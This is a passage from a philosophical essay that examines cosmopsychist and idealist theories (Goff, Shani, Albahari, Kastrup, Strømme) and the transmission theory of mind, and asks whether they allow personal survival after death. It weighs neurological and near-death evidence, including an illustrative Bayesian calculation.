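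Goff can answer that the universe does not know everything. He has suggested that its consciousness may be a mess, with nothing that deserves to be called intelligence. Albahari's example is meant to work even if he is right. Fiona's fear dominates her mind, and that is part of what it feels like. Fred is overwhelmed with excitement because he expects to be reincarnated. In the universe's experience, each of these feelings would be a tiny part among billions, so it is hard to see how either could still be overwhelming. The universe would also have to believe both that there is only one life and that there is more than one, and think both "I am Fiona" and "I am Fred".

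James's second objection was that if we exist only as thoughts in a cosmic mind, we should be exactly as that mind conceives of us. He compared our having perspectives of our own to characters in a novel getting up from the page and going about their own business. Coleman makes a similar point in the argument about subjects that see only red or only blue.

Goff could say that the universe feels the fear as overwhelming from Fiona's perspective, though not from its own. But this sounds more like knowing that Fiona is terrified than being terrified. A friend may know exactly how frightened she is without her fear being an aspect of the friend's mind.

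Goff could instead say that the universe's experience is not unified. Parfit thought that the split-brain patient he discussed had two separate streams of experience. A universe with billions of streams could be terrified in one and excited in another. But Goff's explanation of how we are related to the universe depended on its unity. He took our minds to be aspects of a single experience, as a colour and a sound are aspects of yours, and separate streams are not related in that way.

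Goff accepts that we can't imagine a subject that contains other subjects, but he points out that we can't imagine a four-dimensional object either, and we don't conclude that four-dimensional objects are impossible. He thinks that there is more to a subject than its consciousness, and that we will probably never know what the rest is. This may be true, but a physicalist can reply that if we know so little about subjects, we also know too little to rule out that a subject is just a working brain.

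Albahari concludes that Goff's view is incoherent, which may be slightly too strong. But her argument does show that if the universe's experience is unified in the way Fiona's is, the universe cannot have Fiona's fear in the way she has it.

### Hiding Fiona from the universe

Shani avoids these problems by denying that the universe is aware of Fiona's fear. Albahari objects that Shani cannot also say that the universe is a subject and that Fiona's experiences are in its field of consciousness, because whatever is in a subject's field of consciousness is present to that subject. If her fear is in that field, either the universe feels it or the universe is not a subject.

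In Shani's theory, Fiona consists entirely of the universe's consciousness. This makes her unlike a tapeworm, which lives inside its host but isn't made of the host's consciousness. So even if a tapeworm has sensations that are hidden from its host, that doesn't show that Fiona's experiences could be hidden from the universe.

Shani offers a newer answer in *Cosmopsychism and Non-Śankaran Traditions of Hindu Non-dualism*. He distinguishes two kinds of priority monism. In one, the whole always has parts, as an organism has organs. In the other, which he prefers, the whole originally had no differences within it and produced the many things inside itself. Cosmic consciousness can then include Fiona without being made up of minds like hers, because it could exist without them. To explain how she became separate, he draws on the twentieth-century Indian philosopher Sri Aurobindo, who thought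 that cosmic consciousness limits itself and becomes so absorbed in particular conditions that it forgets what it is.

This means Shani no longer has to build the cosmic subject out of perspectives that exclude one another, but he now has to explain how something with no differences in it could produce any. He cites Big Bang cosmology, in which physicists trace the variety of particles and forces back to a much more uniform early state. It is also unclear whether self-forgetting answers Albahari. A universe that has forgotten itself in Fiona either feels her fear or does not, and Albahari has an objection to each possibility.

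Mathews can say that the part of the universe from which Fiona comes is unconscious. Albahari replies that this makes it hard to explain why Fiona is conscious, and the need to explain that was the reason for believing in a conscious universe. Nagasawa and Wager's theory has no cosmic subject that could be confused about who it is, but Albahari thinks the theory is almost empty until someone explains what consciousness without a subject would be. She tries to explain this in a form of idealism.

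Wager (2020), in *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism*, argues that the problem about subjects is almost identical for both theories, and proposes binocular vision as a model of how several perspectives could exist together. The comparison shows how two views can contribute to one, but two eyes normally belong to a single subject, unlike Fiona and Fred. At present, cosmopsychism does not seem to have a clear advantage over panpsychism on this problem.

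### What death would be

If one of these theories is true, Fiona's death would presumably not make the universe unconscious, any more than her birth made it conscious. So the answer to the first question about survival, whether consciousness continues, is yes for as long as the universe remains conscious. The exception is the variant of Nagasawa and Wager's theory in which cosmic consciousness is not yet experience.

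The answer to the third question, whether memory and character continue, is no unless someone adds to the theory. *What is it like to be the universe?* (Marshall, 2025) describes philosophers' views of the universe's experience, which range from a mess to a mind far superior to ours. A mess would not remember Fiona, and although a superior mind might, the universe being conscious does not imply that it would.

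The four versions differ most on the second question, whether the same subject continues. If Goff is right, Fiona was an aspect of the universe's experience, and that aspect no longer exists. Similarly, when a clock stops ticking, your experience goes on without the sound, and it would be a mistake to ask where the sound went. Oddly, Goff's theory implies that a subject that had all of Fiona's experiences does outlive her, because the universe felt everything she felt. This is not enough for Fiona to survive, because she was never that subject. The universe existed long before her birth and had Fred's experiences too, and Goff does not think that an aspect is identical with the whole.

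In Shani's version, death is like a whirlpool subsiding. Conscious Entities' *Cosmopsychism and the Blobject* (2015) describes the whirlpools as having a temporary identity. The water remains, but the whirlpool was a way the water moved. Because Fiona's experiences were hidden from the universe, no one who had them is left after she dies. Shani's theory therefore offers her less hope of survival than Goff's does, but it deals better with her fear because her experiences are hidden.

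For Mathews, a small self stops maintaining itself at death, while the larger self that contained it lives on. The universe may have felt Fiona's effects, and those effects may last for some time, as the effects of any life do, but they need not include any experience of hers. In Nagasawa and Wager's version, death ends a pattern in a field that endures. That field need not belong to anyone, so it may contain no subject at all, Fiona or anyone else.

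### Does the universe have purposes?

A universe with aims might have a reason to preserve people after death. In his book *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023), Goff argues that the universe does have aims, mainly because several numbers in physics seem to lie within the narrow ranges that allow life. When hydrogen fuses into helium, for example, about 0.007 of its mass becomes energy. If the force that binds nuclei had been weaker and this number had been 0.006, there would have been almost nothing but hydrogen. If the force had been stronger and the number had been 0.008, almost no hydrogen would have been left over from the Big Bang, and so there would have been no water. Goff thinks that such numbers would be very surprising if they were due to chance, but much less so if the universe were directed towards things of value, such as life. One explanation he considers is that the universe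 is a conscious mind that set the numbers itself.

Many physicists instead suppose that there are many universes with different numbers, a few of which allow life. Goff replies that this is like walking into a casino, seeing someone roll one double six after another, and concluding that the casino must be full. Other players would not make this player's luck any more likely. His opponents answer that the cases differ, because nobody could have observed a universe without life. Philosophers still disagree about this and about whether we know enough to say which numbers were probable.

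A purposive universe also makes the decombination problem worse for Goff. If the universe chose the numbers because of the life they would allow, it must have had some idea of what would follow. Such a universe is hardly a mess, and it might well know what happens to people when they die. Fiona's fear would then belong to a mind that knows better, so James's original objection would apply again.

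Even if Goff is right about the numbers, they are evidence only that the universe aims at there being life, and they are just as compatible with death. A gardener can want roses every summer without wanting any particular rose to last. One could fairly object that people are not like roses, because someone who truly values a person will not accept another person as a replacement. A universe that valued Fiona in this way would have a reason to keep her.

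But it might not be able to. Goff does not believe in an all-powerful God, because he thinks such a God would not allow so much suffering. He suggests that a conscious universe might do the best it can within the limits that the laws of physics describe. If those limits explain why the universe does not cure a sick child, they are also a reason to doubt that it could keep her in existence after she dies.

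## Idealism: a universal mind and its separated parts

In Goff's view, the universe is a physical thing that is also conscious. Idealists think matter is only how mind appears, so they deny that there are any physical things that could be conscious. A cosmopsychist can say that a stone has a conscious inner nature, at least as part of the universe, but an idealist thinks the stone has no inner nature of its own. It is like a face on a television screen, which shows that there is a person somewhere but has no person in it.

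Bernardo Kastrup, a Dutch philosopher who first trained as a computer engineer, is the best-known living idealist. He asks whether the universe has consciousness or is in consciousness. On the first view, the universe's measurable structure exists in addition to experience. Kastrup prefers the second view because it needs only one kind of thing. Only experience exists, and the measurable structure is how some of that experience looks to us. By this test, Shani, who compared people to whirlpools in an ocean, is already an idealist.

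Kastrup also uses the television comparison against panpsychists, who infer that a person's mind is made of small minds because the body is made of particles. He thinks that particles are only the smallest elements of what we perceive. If a woman's image on a screen is made of pixels, it does not follow that the woman is too. The warning is fair, but it persuades only those who already think that matter is an image. Most people believe that particles, unlike pixels on a screen, were doing things long before anyone perceived them.

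### How one consciousness becomes many

Kastrup's theory has four main steps:

1. There is only one consciousness, and every experience is something it does.
2. Parts of this consciousness become dissociated, so that their experiences no longer connect with the rest.
3. A living body is what a dissociated part looks like from outside.
4. The rest of the physical world is what the surrounding thoughts of the universal consciousness look like from inside a dissociated part.

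For the first step, Kastrup compares experience to a dance. A dance is just the dancer moving, and one dancer can do many different dances. He also compares experience to a particle in quantum field theory, which is an excitation of a field, roughly as a wave is a disturbance of water.

The second step relies on the fact that one experience normally leads to another. A smell brings back a memory, and the memory prompts a thought. Kastrup draws this as a network of points joined by arrows, in which you can get from any point to any other by following the arrows. Dissociation removes the arrows between one group of points and the rest. The experiences in the group still evoke one another, but they cannot evoke anything outside it. Psychiatrists call the separate personalities of someone with dissociative identity disorder, once known as multiple personality, "alters". Kastrup thinks each of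 us is an alter of the universal consciousness, and that this is why we can't read each other's thoughts.

A missing arrow does not seem to be enough to make a separate subject, though. The hum of a fridge and an ache in your foot may never remind you of each other, yet you can feel both at once. You and your neighbour are separate because nobody feels your ache together with her headache. The network shows which experiences lead to which, but not which of them occur together in one point of view.

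The third step is to settle where the boundaries between alters lie. Kastrup argues that we draw the boundaries of lifeless things for our own convenience. If the spark plugs are part of a car because it cannot run without them, one could say the same of the fuel, the air and the road. But a person can't decide that a chair is part of her body, because she doesn't feel through it and can't move it just by intending to. He concludes that alters are living organisms, down to plants and single cells. As evidence that even a cell has an inner life, he mentions amoebae that build vase-shaped shells from grains of sand.

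This makes the cells in a human body a problem for Kastrup. A white blood cell crawls about and swallows bacteria much as an amoeba swallows its food. If the amoeba is an alter, it is hard to see why the blood cell isn't. But if the blood cell is one too, a person contains a great many alters, which is the arrangement he criticised panpsychists for proposing.

The fourth step explains why the world doesn't seem like thoughts. The thoughts around an alter press on its boundary, and the alter experiences this as colours, sounds and shapes, which need not resemble the thoughts that cause them. Kastrup uses an example from the psychologist Donald Hoffman: a computer file may appear on the screen as a blue rectangle, though nothing in the file is blue or rectangular. People perceive the same world because the same thoughts surround them all. They cannot change its laws by wishing, because the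 boundary separates their wishes from those thoughts. The theory also implies that brain activity should match experience, since a brain is part of what an alter's experience looks like to others.

### Can one mind contain several subjects?

Mathews had already suggested that a cosmic mind might contain selves whose experiences it does not share. Kastrup thinks psychiatrists have observed something like this in dissociation, and that dissociation therefore solves the decombination problem. He relies on three main pieces of evidence.

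The oldest is a case that the Boston physician Morton Prince described in the early twentieth century. One of the personalities of his patient, "Miss Beauchamp", seemed to remain conscious and active while another was in control. If so, there were two streams of experience at once. But the evidence was what the patient said and did afterwards, and people can sincerely seem to remember experiences they did not have.

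The second case is from Germany. In 2015 Hans Strasburger and Bruno Waldvogel described a woman whom doctors had wrongly diagnosed as blind from brain damage. After fifteen years she began to regain her sight during psychotherapy, at first only in some of her personalities. The researchers used electrodes on her scalp to record her brain's response to a visual pattern. The response was normal when a sighted personality was in control and absent when a blind one was, and she could switch between them within seconds.

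This result is striking, but it comes from a single patient, and healthy people can weaken the same response by letting their eyes go out of focus. Strasburger and Waldvogel themselves suggested that her brain was blocking visual signals at an early stage. The recordings fit one subject who sometimes sees and sometimes does not as well as they fit two separate subjects.

The third is a brain-imaging study from 2014, in which Yolanda Schlumpf and colleagues measured blood flow in a small group of patients at rest. They scanned each patient in two states, one in which the patient coped with daily life and one in which the patient remained absorbed in past trauma. Healthy actors role-played the same two states. In the patients, the thalamus had more blood flow in the everyday state, while areas including those for touch and movement had more in the traumatised state. The actors showed a different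 pattern, with activity in regions people use for visual imagery.

Kastrup takes the scans to show that dissociation has a recognisable outward appearance, and suggests that living bodies are what dissociation in the universal consciousness looks like from the outside. The study is evidence against patients merely acting. But any two mental states this different would probably look different in a scanner, whether they belonged to one subject or two.

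Other research suggests that a patient's personalities share more memories than the patient believes. In 2003 the Dutch psychologist Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues tested whether patients in one personality could remember what they had learned in another. Of 31 patients, 21 said they remembered nothing of the learning session. Yet the patients' scores for recall and recognition did not differ from those of healthy people with no amnesia. The material was emotionally neutral, so the result might not hold for memories of trauma.

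None of these studies rules out several subjects in one patient, and Parfit's split-brain case gives some independent reason to take the idea seriously. But the patient has one brain, and a physicalist will say that changes in how its regions communicate explain the division. No comparable explanation is available for the division of a universal consciousness that existed before there were any brains. Kastrup will reply that the patient's brain is only an appearance of dissociation. That fits his theory, but someone who doubts the theory has no reason to accept it.

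### Death as the end of dissociation

Kastrup thinks metabolism, the chemical activity that keeps an organism alive, is what dissociation looks like from outside. He says the boundary around a person's experience seems to become porous when metabolism slows or stops. Death would then be what the end of dissociation looks like from outside.

Kastrup applied this idea to death in an essay for *Theories of Consciousness and Death* (2016), an issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Exploration & Research* that Gregory Nixon edited. When the barriers between a patient's personalities come down, she can regain memories that only one of them had and a wider sense of who she is. He argues that death expands a person's inner life in the same way but on a larger scale, bringing more memories, stronger or richer emotions and a broader identity. He treats near-death experiences and psychedelic trances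 as indirect support, though what they show depends on the wider evidence about brains.

His theory does not guarantee that Fiona's memories survive and join a much larger stock, as he claims. Restoring the arrows between her experiences and everything else would give the universal consciousness access to her memories only if they still existed. On his account, her experiences are patterns of activity, so they could end when the activity stops, just as a dance ends when the dancer stops, even though the dancer remains.

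Kastrup's explanation of brains makes this worse. If a brain is what a person's inner life looks like from outside, then the loss of brain tissue in dementia is presumably what losing memories looks like. The natural reading of the brain's complete decay after death would be that all the person's memories are lost. He could answer that the brain is only how memories look across a boundary, and that once the boundary is gone, they can exist without looking like anything. This is possible, but then no one could tell from outside whether a dead person's memories have joined a larger mind or ended.

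It is also unclear who would have the memories. Kastrup says that different alters are different subjects. If Fiona is an alter, she seems to end when the boundary that made her an alter disappears. But he also says that every alter's basic sense of being an "I" belongs to the universal consciousness, and that our separation from it is an illusion. In that case the "I" in Fiona does not end, but it is as much Fred's as hers.

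### Albahari's consciousness without a subject

In Kastrup's theory, the universal consciousness has thoughts, whereas Albahari's theory has no thinker. She draws on Advaita ("non-dual") Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, and on Aldous Huxley's idea that mystics in many religions have discovered the same truth.

In Albahari's theory, universal consciousness has no subject and no objects for a subject to focus on. It lies outside space and time, and the universe depends on it, whereas in Goff's theory universal consciousness belongs to the universe. It is also the background of every individual's experience. We fail to notice this because we have the illusion of being a separate self, which she thinks meditation can remove.

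Her theory avoids the problem that Fiona and Fred posed for Goff, because their feelings and beliefs conflict only if the same subject has them all. If universal consciousness has no perspective, no subject has to combine them, since Fiona's fear exists in her perspective and Fred's excitement exists in his.

Albahari instead has to explain how there could be any perspectives at all. Goff began with a subject and tried to derive smaller ones from it, whereas she begins with something that has no viewpoint, place or history. She calls the task formidable and warns that it may stretch the idea of one thing grounding another beyond its usual use. Many philosophers would also deny that consciousness can exist without a subject.

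On death, Albahari quotes the twentieth-century Advaita teacher Nisargadatta Maharaj: "Nobody is dying, because nobody was born." If universal consciousness is outside time, Fiona's death cannot end it. For the same reason, it doesn't carry on after her death, any more than the number seven does. Nor could it remember her, because remembering happens at one time and concerns an earlier one. Fiona is afraid of losing her own perspective on the world, and on Albahari's theory she does lose it. Albahari can reply that Fiona was wrong to think this perspective was what she fundamentally was.

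### Being sugar or tasting it

Hindu philosophers have argued for centuries about whether this would be a good outcome. Their dispute concerns Brahman, the ultimate reality described in the ancient texts called the Upanishads. In one famous passage, a father teaches his son about the source of everything and tells him, "You are that."

Shankara, the eighth-century philosopher who gave Advaita its classic form, took the sentence literally. He held that the true self is identical with Brahman, which is pure consciousness, and that only ignorance makes it seem that there are many selves. Advaitins compare a person to the space inside a pot. It seems to be a separate thing with its own shape, but when the pot breaks, nothing has to move to rejoin the space outside.

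Ramanuja, who lived in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, is the main philosopher of the rival school, Vishishtadvaita, or "qualified non-dualism". He held that Brahman is a personal God and that souls and matter are real. They depend completely on God, as a living body depends on its soul, and cannot exist apart from him. In this sense there is only one reality. But a liberated soul remains distinct from God, as a knower that enjoys his presence for ever. Ramanuja took "You are that" to mean that God is the inner self of the son, not that the son is God. Because he thought matter was real, he was not an idealist in Kastrup's sense.

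The eighteenth-century Bengali poet Ramprasad Sen, a devotee of the goddess Kali, belonged to neither school, but he described the choice between them when he said that he loved eating sugar and had no wish to become sugar. Sugar can't taste anything, so its sweetness can only be enjoyed by someone separate from it.

Ramanuja made a similar point. People seek liberation to be free from suffering, and he thought that anyone who learned it would destroy the "I" would turn away as soon as liberation was mentioned. An Advaitin can reply that Brahman, unlike sugar, is itself consciousness and bliss and needs nobody else to taste it. This answers the sugar objection but does not quite answer Ramanuja's. A person who hopes for that bliss expects to enjoy it as the particular person she is, so the Advaitin must also persuade her that she never was that person.

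Ramanuja also asked whose ignorance makes one self appear to be many. He argued that it cannot be Brahman's, because Brahman is perfect knowledge, or the individual self's, because that self is supposed to result from the ignorance. Some Advaitins answered that ignorance and individual selves have always produced each other, like seeds and plants, in a series with no beginning. But this doesn't explain why the series exists at all, and Kastrup has similar difficulty explaining why the universal consciousness ever dissociated.

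In Kastrup's theory, every death ends a dissociation, whereas Shankara and Ramanuja believed that most people who die are reborn, because death does not remove ignorance or the effects of past actions. Only the liberated escape rebirth, and Shankara thought a person could be liberated while still alive. So neither philosopher would have told Fiona that merely dying would unite her with Brahman.

### Maria Strømme's universal field

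In November 2025 the physics journal *AIP Advances* published a paper by Maria Strømme that uses quantum mechanics to formulate a theory of this kind. Strømme is a professor at Uppsala University in Sweden who works on nanotechnology. In an interview for the university's *Consciousness as the foundation* (2025), she said that consciousness comes first and that time, space and matter arise afterwards. According to the article, individual consciousness does not end at death but returns to the universal field it came from, and she has described this return in quantum-mechanical terms.

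Closer To Truth's *Strømme’s Universal Consciousness as Foundational Field* describes the formalism. In Strømme's model, there was only a field of consciousness before the Big Bang, without space, time or structure. She calls it Φ, which is unrelated to the Φ of integrated information theory. The field was in a superposition, a quantum state that combines many possibilities, in this case every possible configuration of reality. What she calls universal thought, which is not anybody's thinking, made the field collapse into definite states. One mechanism she proposes is symmetry breaking, in which a uniform state gives way to a structured one, as when a pencil balanced on its tip falls in one direction. Individual minds are localised excitations of the field, and at death they become part of it again.

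The comparison with physics gives less reason to expect survival after death than it seems to. When an electron and a positron annihilate each other, the electron field remains, but no physicist concludes that the electron has survived by returning to it. If a mind is related to a field of consciousness in the same way, the natural conclusion is that the field outlasts the mind. Describing the mind's return to the field in equations does not change this unless something in the equations represents the dead person and can be shown to persist.

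The Swedish philosopher Olle Lövgren objects to the theory at a more basic level in *Börja med människan, inte kosmos* ("Begin with the human being, not the cosmos", 2026). He gives the example of eating ground Sichuan pepper. He cannot describe its flowery, cool taste, but it tastes a specific way to him. He argues that every experience has some definite character. Strømme's original field has no definite features, so he cannot understand what it means to call it conscious. Much the same objection applies to Albahari's universal consciousness, and she would point to meditators who report experiencing awareness with no objects. Strømme could give the same answer, even though her field existed before there was anyone to meditate.

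Strømme predicts that focused mental states might cause small anomalies in physical systems, that two people meditating might affect each other's brain activity, and that wars or natural disasters might have detectable effects on the field. Lövgren doubts that anyone could define "focused intention" precisely enough for a proper experiment. He also argues that if a failure to find such effects would refute the theory, it is already in trouble, because reputable journals have not reported any. If that failure would not refute it, in his view, the predictions do not really test the theory. He adds that the theory barely addresses what consciousness does for an organism, how it relates to attention, or whether perception can be unconscious. An idealist could reply that those are questions for psychologists, but Strømme had offered her theory as science.

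Her colleagues objected before Lövgren did. Brenner and Zabzine's *Statement* (2025) distanced Uppsala's physics and astronomy department from the paper in December and criticised the university's handling of the matter. The journal later retracted the paper. Uppsala University's *(Unpublished article) Consciousness as the foundation* (2025) carries a note of the retraction dated 13 May 2026, and the university withdrew its interview six days later. The note gives no reasons, so the case against the theory has to rest on objections like Lövgren's.

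Three writers defended the theory in Forskning & Framsteg's *Strømmes teori om medvetandet är värd att ta på allvar* (2026) ("Strømme's theory of consciousness is worth taking seriously"), appealing to near-death experiences and parapsychology. They also argued, as Goff sometimes does, from decades of failure to explain consciousness. Lövgren replied in Forskning & Framsteg's *Nära döden-upplevelser ryms inom vanlig vetenskap* (2026) ("Near-death experiences fit within ordinary science") that the past twenty years have produced at least three testable theories of consciousness, and that science usually advances in small steps. He may be too optimistic about how much those theories will explain. But even if brain research failed completely to explain consciousness, that would not favour Strømme's field over Kastrup's dissociated mind, or over a dualism in which consciousness ends with the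 brain.

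## Whether the brain produces consciousness or only channels it

Everyone in this debate accepts that a blow to the head can knock a person out. Physicalists usually say this is because the brain produces consciousness, in which case a person's consciousness should end when her brain permanently stops working. Defenders of the transmission theory say the brain channels or limits a consciousness it does not produce. If they are right, the source of her consciousness could outlast her brain, much as a station keeps broadcasting after a radio breaks.

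### Kettles, prisms and organ pipes

The best-known defence of the transmission theory is *Human Immortality*, a lecture William James gave at Harvard in 1897. James accepted for the sake of argument that thought is a function of the brain, but pointed out that there is more than one kind of function. A kettle produces steam, whereas a prism separates the colours in white light without making any light. Similarly, the keys of an organ let air into different pipes, which shape its sound, but the air comes from elsewhere. Gäb (2023) explains in *Non-personal immortality* that steam depends on the kettle for its existence, while light depends on the prism only for its qualities.

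James suggested that the brain might transmit consciousness as a prism transmits light. It would let a lot through when fully active and very little in heavy sleep. When the brain died, that consciousness would disappear from this world, but its source would remain. Kastrup's idealism is a recent, related view.

James said that, strictly speaking, scientists observe only that consciousness changes when the brain does. Both theories predict this. Nobody knows how a brain could produce or transmit consciousness, so James thought the two theories were even on that point.

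Correlation alone cannot decide whether the brain produces consciousness or only channels it. We know that a prism doesn't make light because we can remove the prism and still see the beam, but nobody has found a way to remove a brain and observe any consciousness that had been passing through it.

James preferred transmission for three reasons:

1. Consciousness does not have to begin from nothing in every new brain. It already exists, which also fits well with idealism.
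2. The German psychologist Gustav Fechner had proposed that bodily activity must reach a certain threshold before there is consciousness, and that the threshold rises and falls. A barrier that lets through more or less consciousness would explain this.
3. Transmission would make sense of religious conversions, apparitions of the dying, and mediums who know things they could not have learned through their senses.

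The first reason replaces one problem with another, because James has to explain how a single source becomes many private minds. The second doesn't favor transmission over production, because something that is produced can also have a threshold. Wood, for example, has to reach a certain temperature before it produces fire. The third would be evidence for transmission if the reports were true. James believed that some were, but Stokes, after four decades of reading parapsychology, concluded in *The Elusiveness of Souls* that the evidence is against them.

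### What damage to the brain takes away

James's audience knew that a blow to the head could abolish memory. Neurologists have since found that the losses can be very specific. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Molaison lived until 2008 but could hardly form any new lasting memories of events. Yet over several days he got better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, without remembering that he had done it before. The Secular Frontier's *The Myth of an Afterlife Chapter 10* (2022) quotes an even narrower example, in which damage to one region on the left side of the brain stops people from naming tools but not other things.

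Character can change too. In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old teacher who had developed a sexual interest in children, which he said he had never had before. He had a large tumour pressing on the front of his brain. The urges went away when surgeons removed it. When the urges came back, a scan showed that the tumour had grown back.

In dementia the damage is more widespread. In 1991 Robert Terry and colleagues compared the brains of 15 people with Alzheimer's disease with their scores on mental tests. The scores tracked the density of connections between nerve cells much more closely than they tracked the plaques and tangles typical of the disease. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols later surveyed 248 people whose relatives had a degenerative disease. Changes in a patient's moral character contributed most to a relative's feeling that the patient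 was no longer the same person, while memory loss made no measurable difference.

General anaesthetics remove nearly all consciousness at once, though it is hard to be sure what a patient felt if she remembers nothing. In a 2004 American study, 25 of 19,575 surgical patients remembered being aware during the operation. In a 2017 study, doctors kept the muscle-paralysing drug out of one forearm and asked 260 anaesthetised patients to squeeze a hand. Twelve did, and none remembered it afterwards. So some patients are conscious and forget, which is a reason to doubt that the drugs always work, but not to think that patients usually stay conscious when the drugs do work.

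### Augustine's argument

Keith Augustine, who co-edited the book *The Myth of an Afterlife*, argues from this kind of evidence that death is the end. His argument, which is partly Hume's, runs roughly as follows:

1. In general, the more damage there is to a brain, the more the mind loses.
2. We would expect this if human minds need working brains, but not if they can do without them.
3. Death destroys the brain completely.
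4. So death very probably ends the mind.

Augustine, in *Evidence or Prejudice*, grants that all this evidence is logically compatible with minds surviving death. But if severe brain damage usually left people's minds intact or improved them, he argues, that would be excellent evidence that minds do not need brains, and it is not what we find. He also points out that his conclusion does not require physicalism, because a mind that needed both a brain and some non-physical ingredient would still end when the brain did.

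The parapsychologist John Palmer finds the argument exasperating, and once put up a sign in his office that read "Dualists believe in brains!" In *Survival and the Mind-Body Problem*, he says dualists think the mind acts on the brain and the brain produces behaviour, so brain damage will impair behaviour even if nothing is wrong with the mind.

This explains what other people see, but not what the patient experiences. If Palmer's picture were complete, being knocked out should feel like being paralysed, wide awake but unable to move or speak. People who come round from a faint do not usually say they were awake throughout. Dementia patients do not seem to be thinking clearly and merely unable to express it, either. Early in the disease, many say they notice themselves forgetting things.

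The anthropologist James Matlock, who believes in reincarnation, replies in *Whose Prejudice* by pointing to people with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose efforts to change their behaviour also changed their brains. Augustine answers that this is no surprise if making an effort happens in the brain or depends on it. Matlock admits that such cases are consistent with a mind that exists independently of the body but don't prove that there is one.

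Matlock also thinks that personality is mostly subconscious and can continue while a person is not aware of anything, as it does in sleep. But a sleeper has a living brain that could store her personality, so sleep does not show that it is stored anywhere else. And if the personality stayed subconscious after death, no one would be aware of having survived.

### A worked example with Bayes's rule

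Palmer complains that both sides predict the same evidence. Sudduth (2024) states in *The Augustine-Braude Bigelow Survival Debate* that an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more expected on the first than on the second. Bayes's rule makes this precise. For each hypothesis, you multiply its probability before considering the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divide each result by the total of the results so that the final probabilities add up to one.

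Consider three hypotheses:

- **Dependence:** a human mind cannot exist without a working brain.
- **Intact mind:** the mind has its own memory and character, and the brain only connects it to the body.
- **Shaped transmission:** consciousness comes from elsewhere, but the brain gives it its memory and character.

The evidence is that particular injuries remove particular memories, abilities and traits, including from the patient's own point of view. The numbers below are made up to illustrate the method, and they start with an even split between the view that consciousness depends on the brain and the alternatives, as Palmer says Augustine's calculation does.

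| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability it gives the evidence | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.4500 | about 65% |
| Intact mind | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | about 2% |
| Shaped transmission | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.2250 | about 33% |

The probability of the intact-mind hypothesis falls from 25 per cent to about 2. Palmer would say that 0.05 is far too low. If he used 0.90 instead, all three hypotheses would keep their original probabilities. So the result depends on whether an independent mind would be expected to lose its own memories when a brain is injured, and it is hard to see why it would.

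Dependence and shaped transmission predict the evidence equally well, so it cannot favour either, and James was right on this point. Dependence is still twice as probable as shaped transmission, as it was before this evidence.

The choice between them therefore depends on how plausible each was to begin with. Augustine thinks that transmission theorists make their theory fit the evidence by adding assumptions nobody can test, much as someone could explain every fossil by saying that God made the world look old. Each added assumption could be false, so the theory's starting probability should be lower. An idealist can reply that she already had reasons to believe in a consciousness beyond brains, and did not invent it to explain brain injuries. That seems fair, but her case then depends on those reasons and not on anything neurologists have found.

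### The dilemma

This leaves people who hope for personal survival with a dilemma, as Augustine and the neuroscientist Yonatan Fishman have argued in detail. If memory and character can exist without a brain, it is surprising that brain injuries take them away. If they depend on the brain, the losses are expected, but whatever survives death has no memory or character.

Palmer comes close to accepting the second option. He assigns to the brain everything that a very intelligent computer could do, so the only thing the mind can do on its own is have subjective experience. If he is right, a woman with Alzheimer's disease might keep her capacity for experience after she dies, but this would not bring back her memories of her daughter.

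The philosopher Corliss Lamont made a similar point against James. If the brain is a stained-glass window, he said, then we are the coloured light and not the white light behind it. Matlock asks why we can't be both. Perhaps we can, but the colours distinguish one person from another, and they depend on the glass. What losing them would mean is a separate question, which James left to later lecturers.

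Someone who believes we survive death might instead say that a second copy of our memories and character exists outside the brain. James later allowed that a larger self might keep a record of our lives, and an injured brain might only block our access to it. The injured person would then be like a driver whose windscreen has iced over, who can't see the road but could if she got out of the car. This comparison works well for blindness caused by brain damage but not for Molaison or the teacher, because ice on a windscreen doesn't make a driver forget yesterday or want different things.

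The copy theory also oddly implies that partial damage to the brain would block a person's memories, while complete destruction would restore them. Stokes argues that if the brain filters consciousness, damage should let more of it through, and Alzheimer's disease should make the mind clearer. Palmer answers that the brain both filters and transmits, and that damage rarely disables the filter completely. But if both functions stop at death, we can't tell from this answer what the mind could still do.

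Sudduth describes two twentieth-century proposals in which something less than a person might survive death. C. D. Broad thought that a "psychic factor", a basis for personality but not itself a person, might persist. H. H. Price suggested that thoughts and images might persist without the self-awareness they once belonged to. Both proposals avoid the dilemma by giving up personal survival, which is what most people wanted.

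### Near-death experiences

The strongest evidence that a mind can work without a brain would be a case of someone being conscious while their brain was not working. Many people who have been close to death report leaving their body, passing through a tunnel towards a light, meeting dead relatives or reviewing their lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 1982 poll found that about 5 per cent of American adults had had such an experience.

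The details vary between cultures. Americans and Europeans often meet a guide who advises them to go back, while people in India are sometimes told there has been a clerical error. Some people have met friends who were still alive. So these experiences do not seem to be straightforward views of another world. But even a largely imaginary experience could happen without a working brain, so researchers have tried to find out whether patients perceive things they could not have seen or heard.

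The largest recent attempt is AWARE II, which Sam Parnia and colleagues published in 2023. When a patient's heart stopped in one of 25 hospitals, researchers tried to place a tablet showing images near the patient's head, along with headphones that played the names of three fruits. They studied 567 cardiac arrests, which only 53 patients survived, and 28 of the survivors could be interviewed. Of these, 11 reported memories or perceptions that suggested some consciousness, and 6 had what the researchers called a transcendent "recalled experience of death". Nobody identified the image. One person identified the fruits, which might have been luck or ordinary hearing.

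Parnia and colleagues also recorded brain activity in some patients. Rhythms that normally go with consciousness sometimes appeared as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, which may mean that brains tolerate a loss of oxygen better than doctors thought. This makes it harder to argue that experiences during resuscitation happen without a working brain. None of the patients who described an experience had usable recordings, so nobody can say what their brains were doing at the time.

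Timing is a problem even in the most famous case. The American singer Pam Reynolds described events from a 1991 operation in which surgeons cooled her body and stopped her heart. Palmer, who is sympathetic to the idea of survival, points out that her own memory is the only evidence that the whole experience happened while her brain was inactive. He adds that if she did learn about the surgical saw by paranormal means, she might have foreseen it while her brain was still working.

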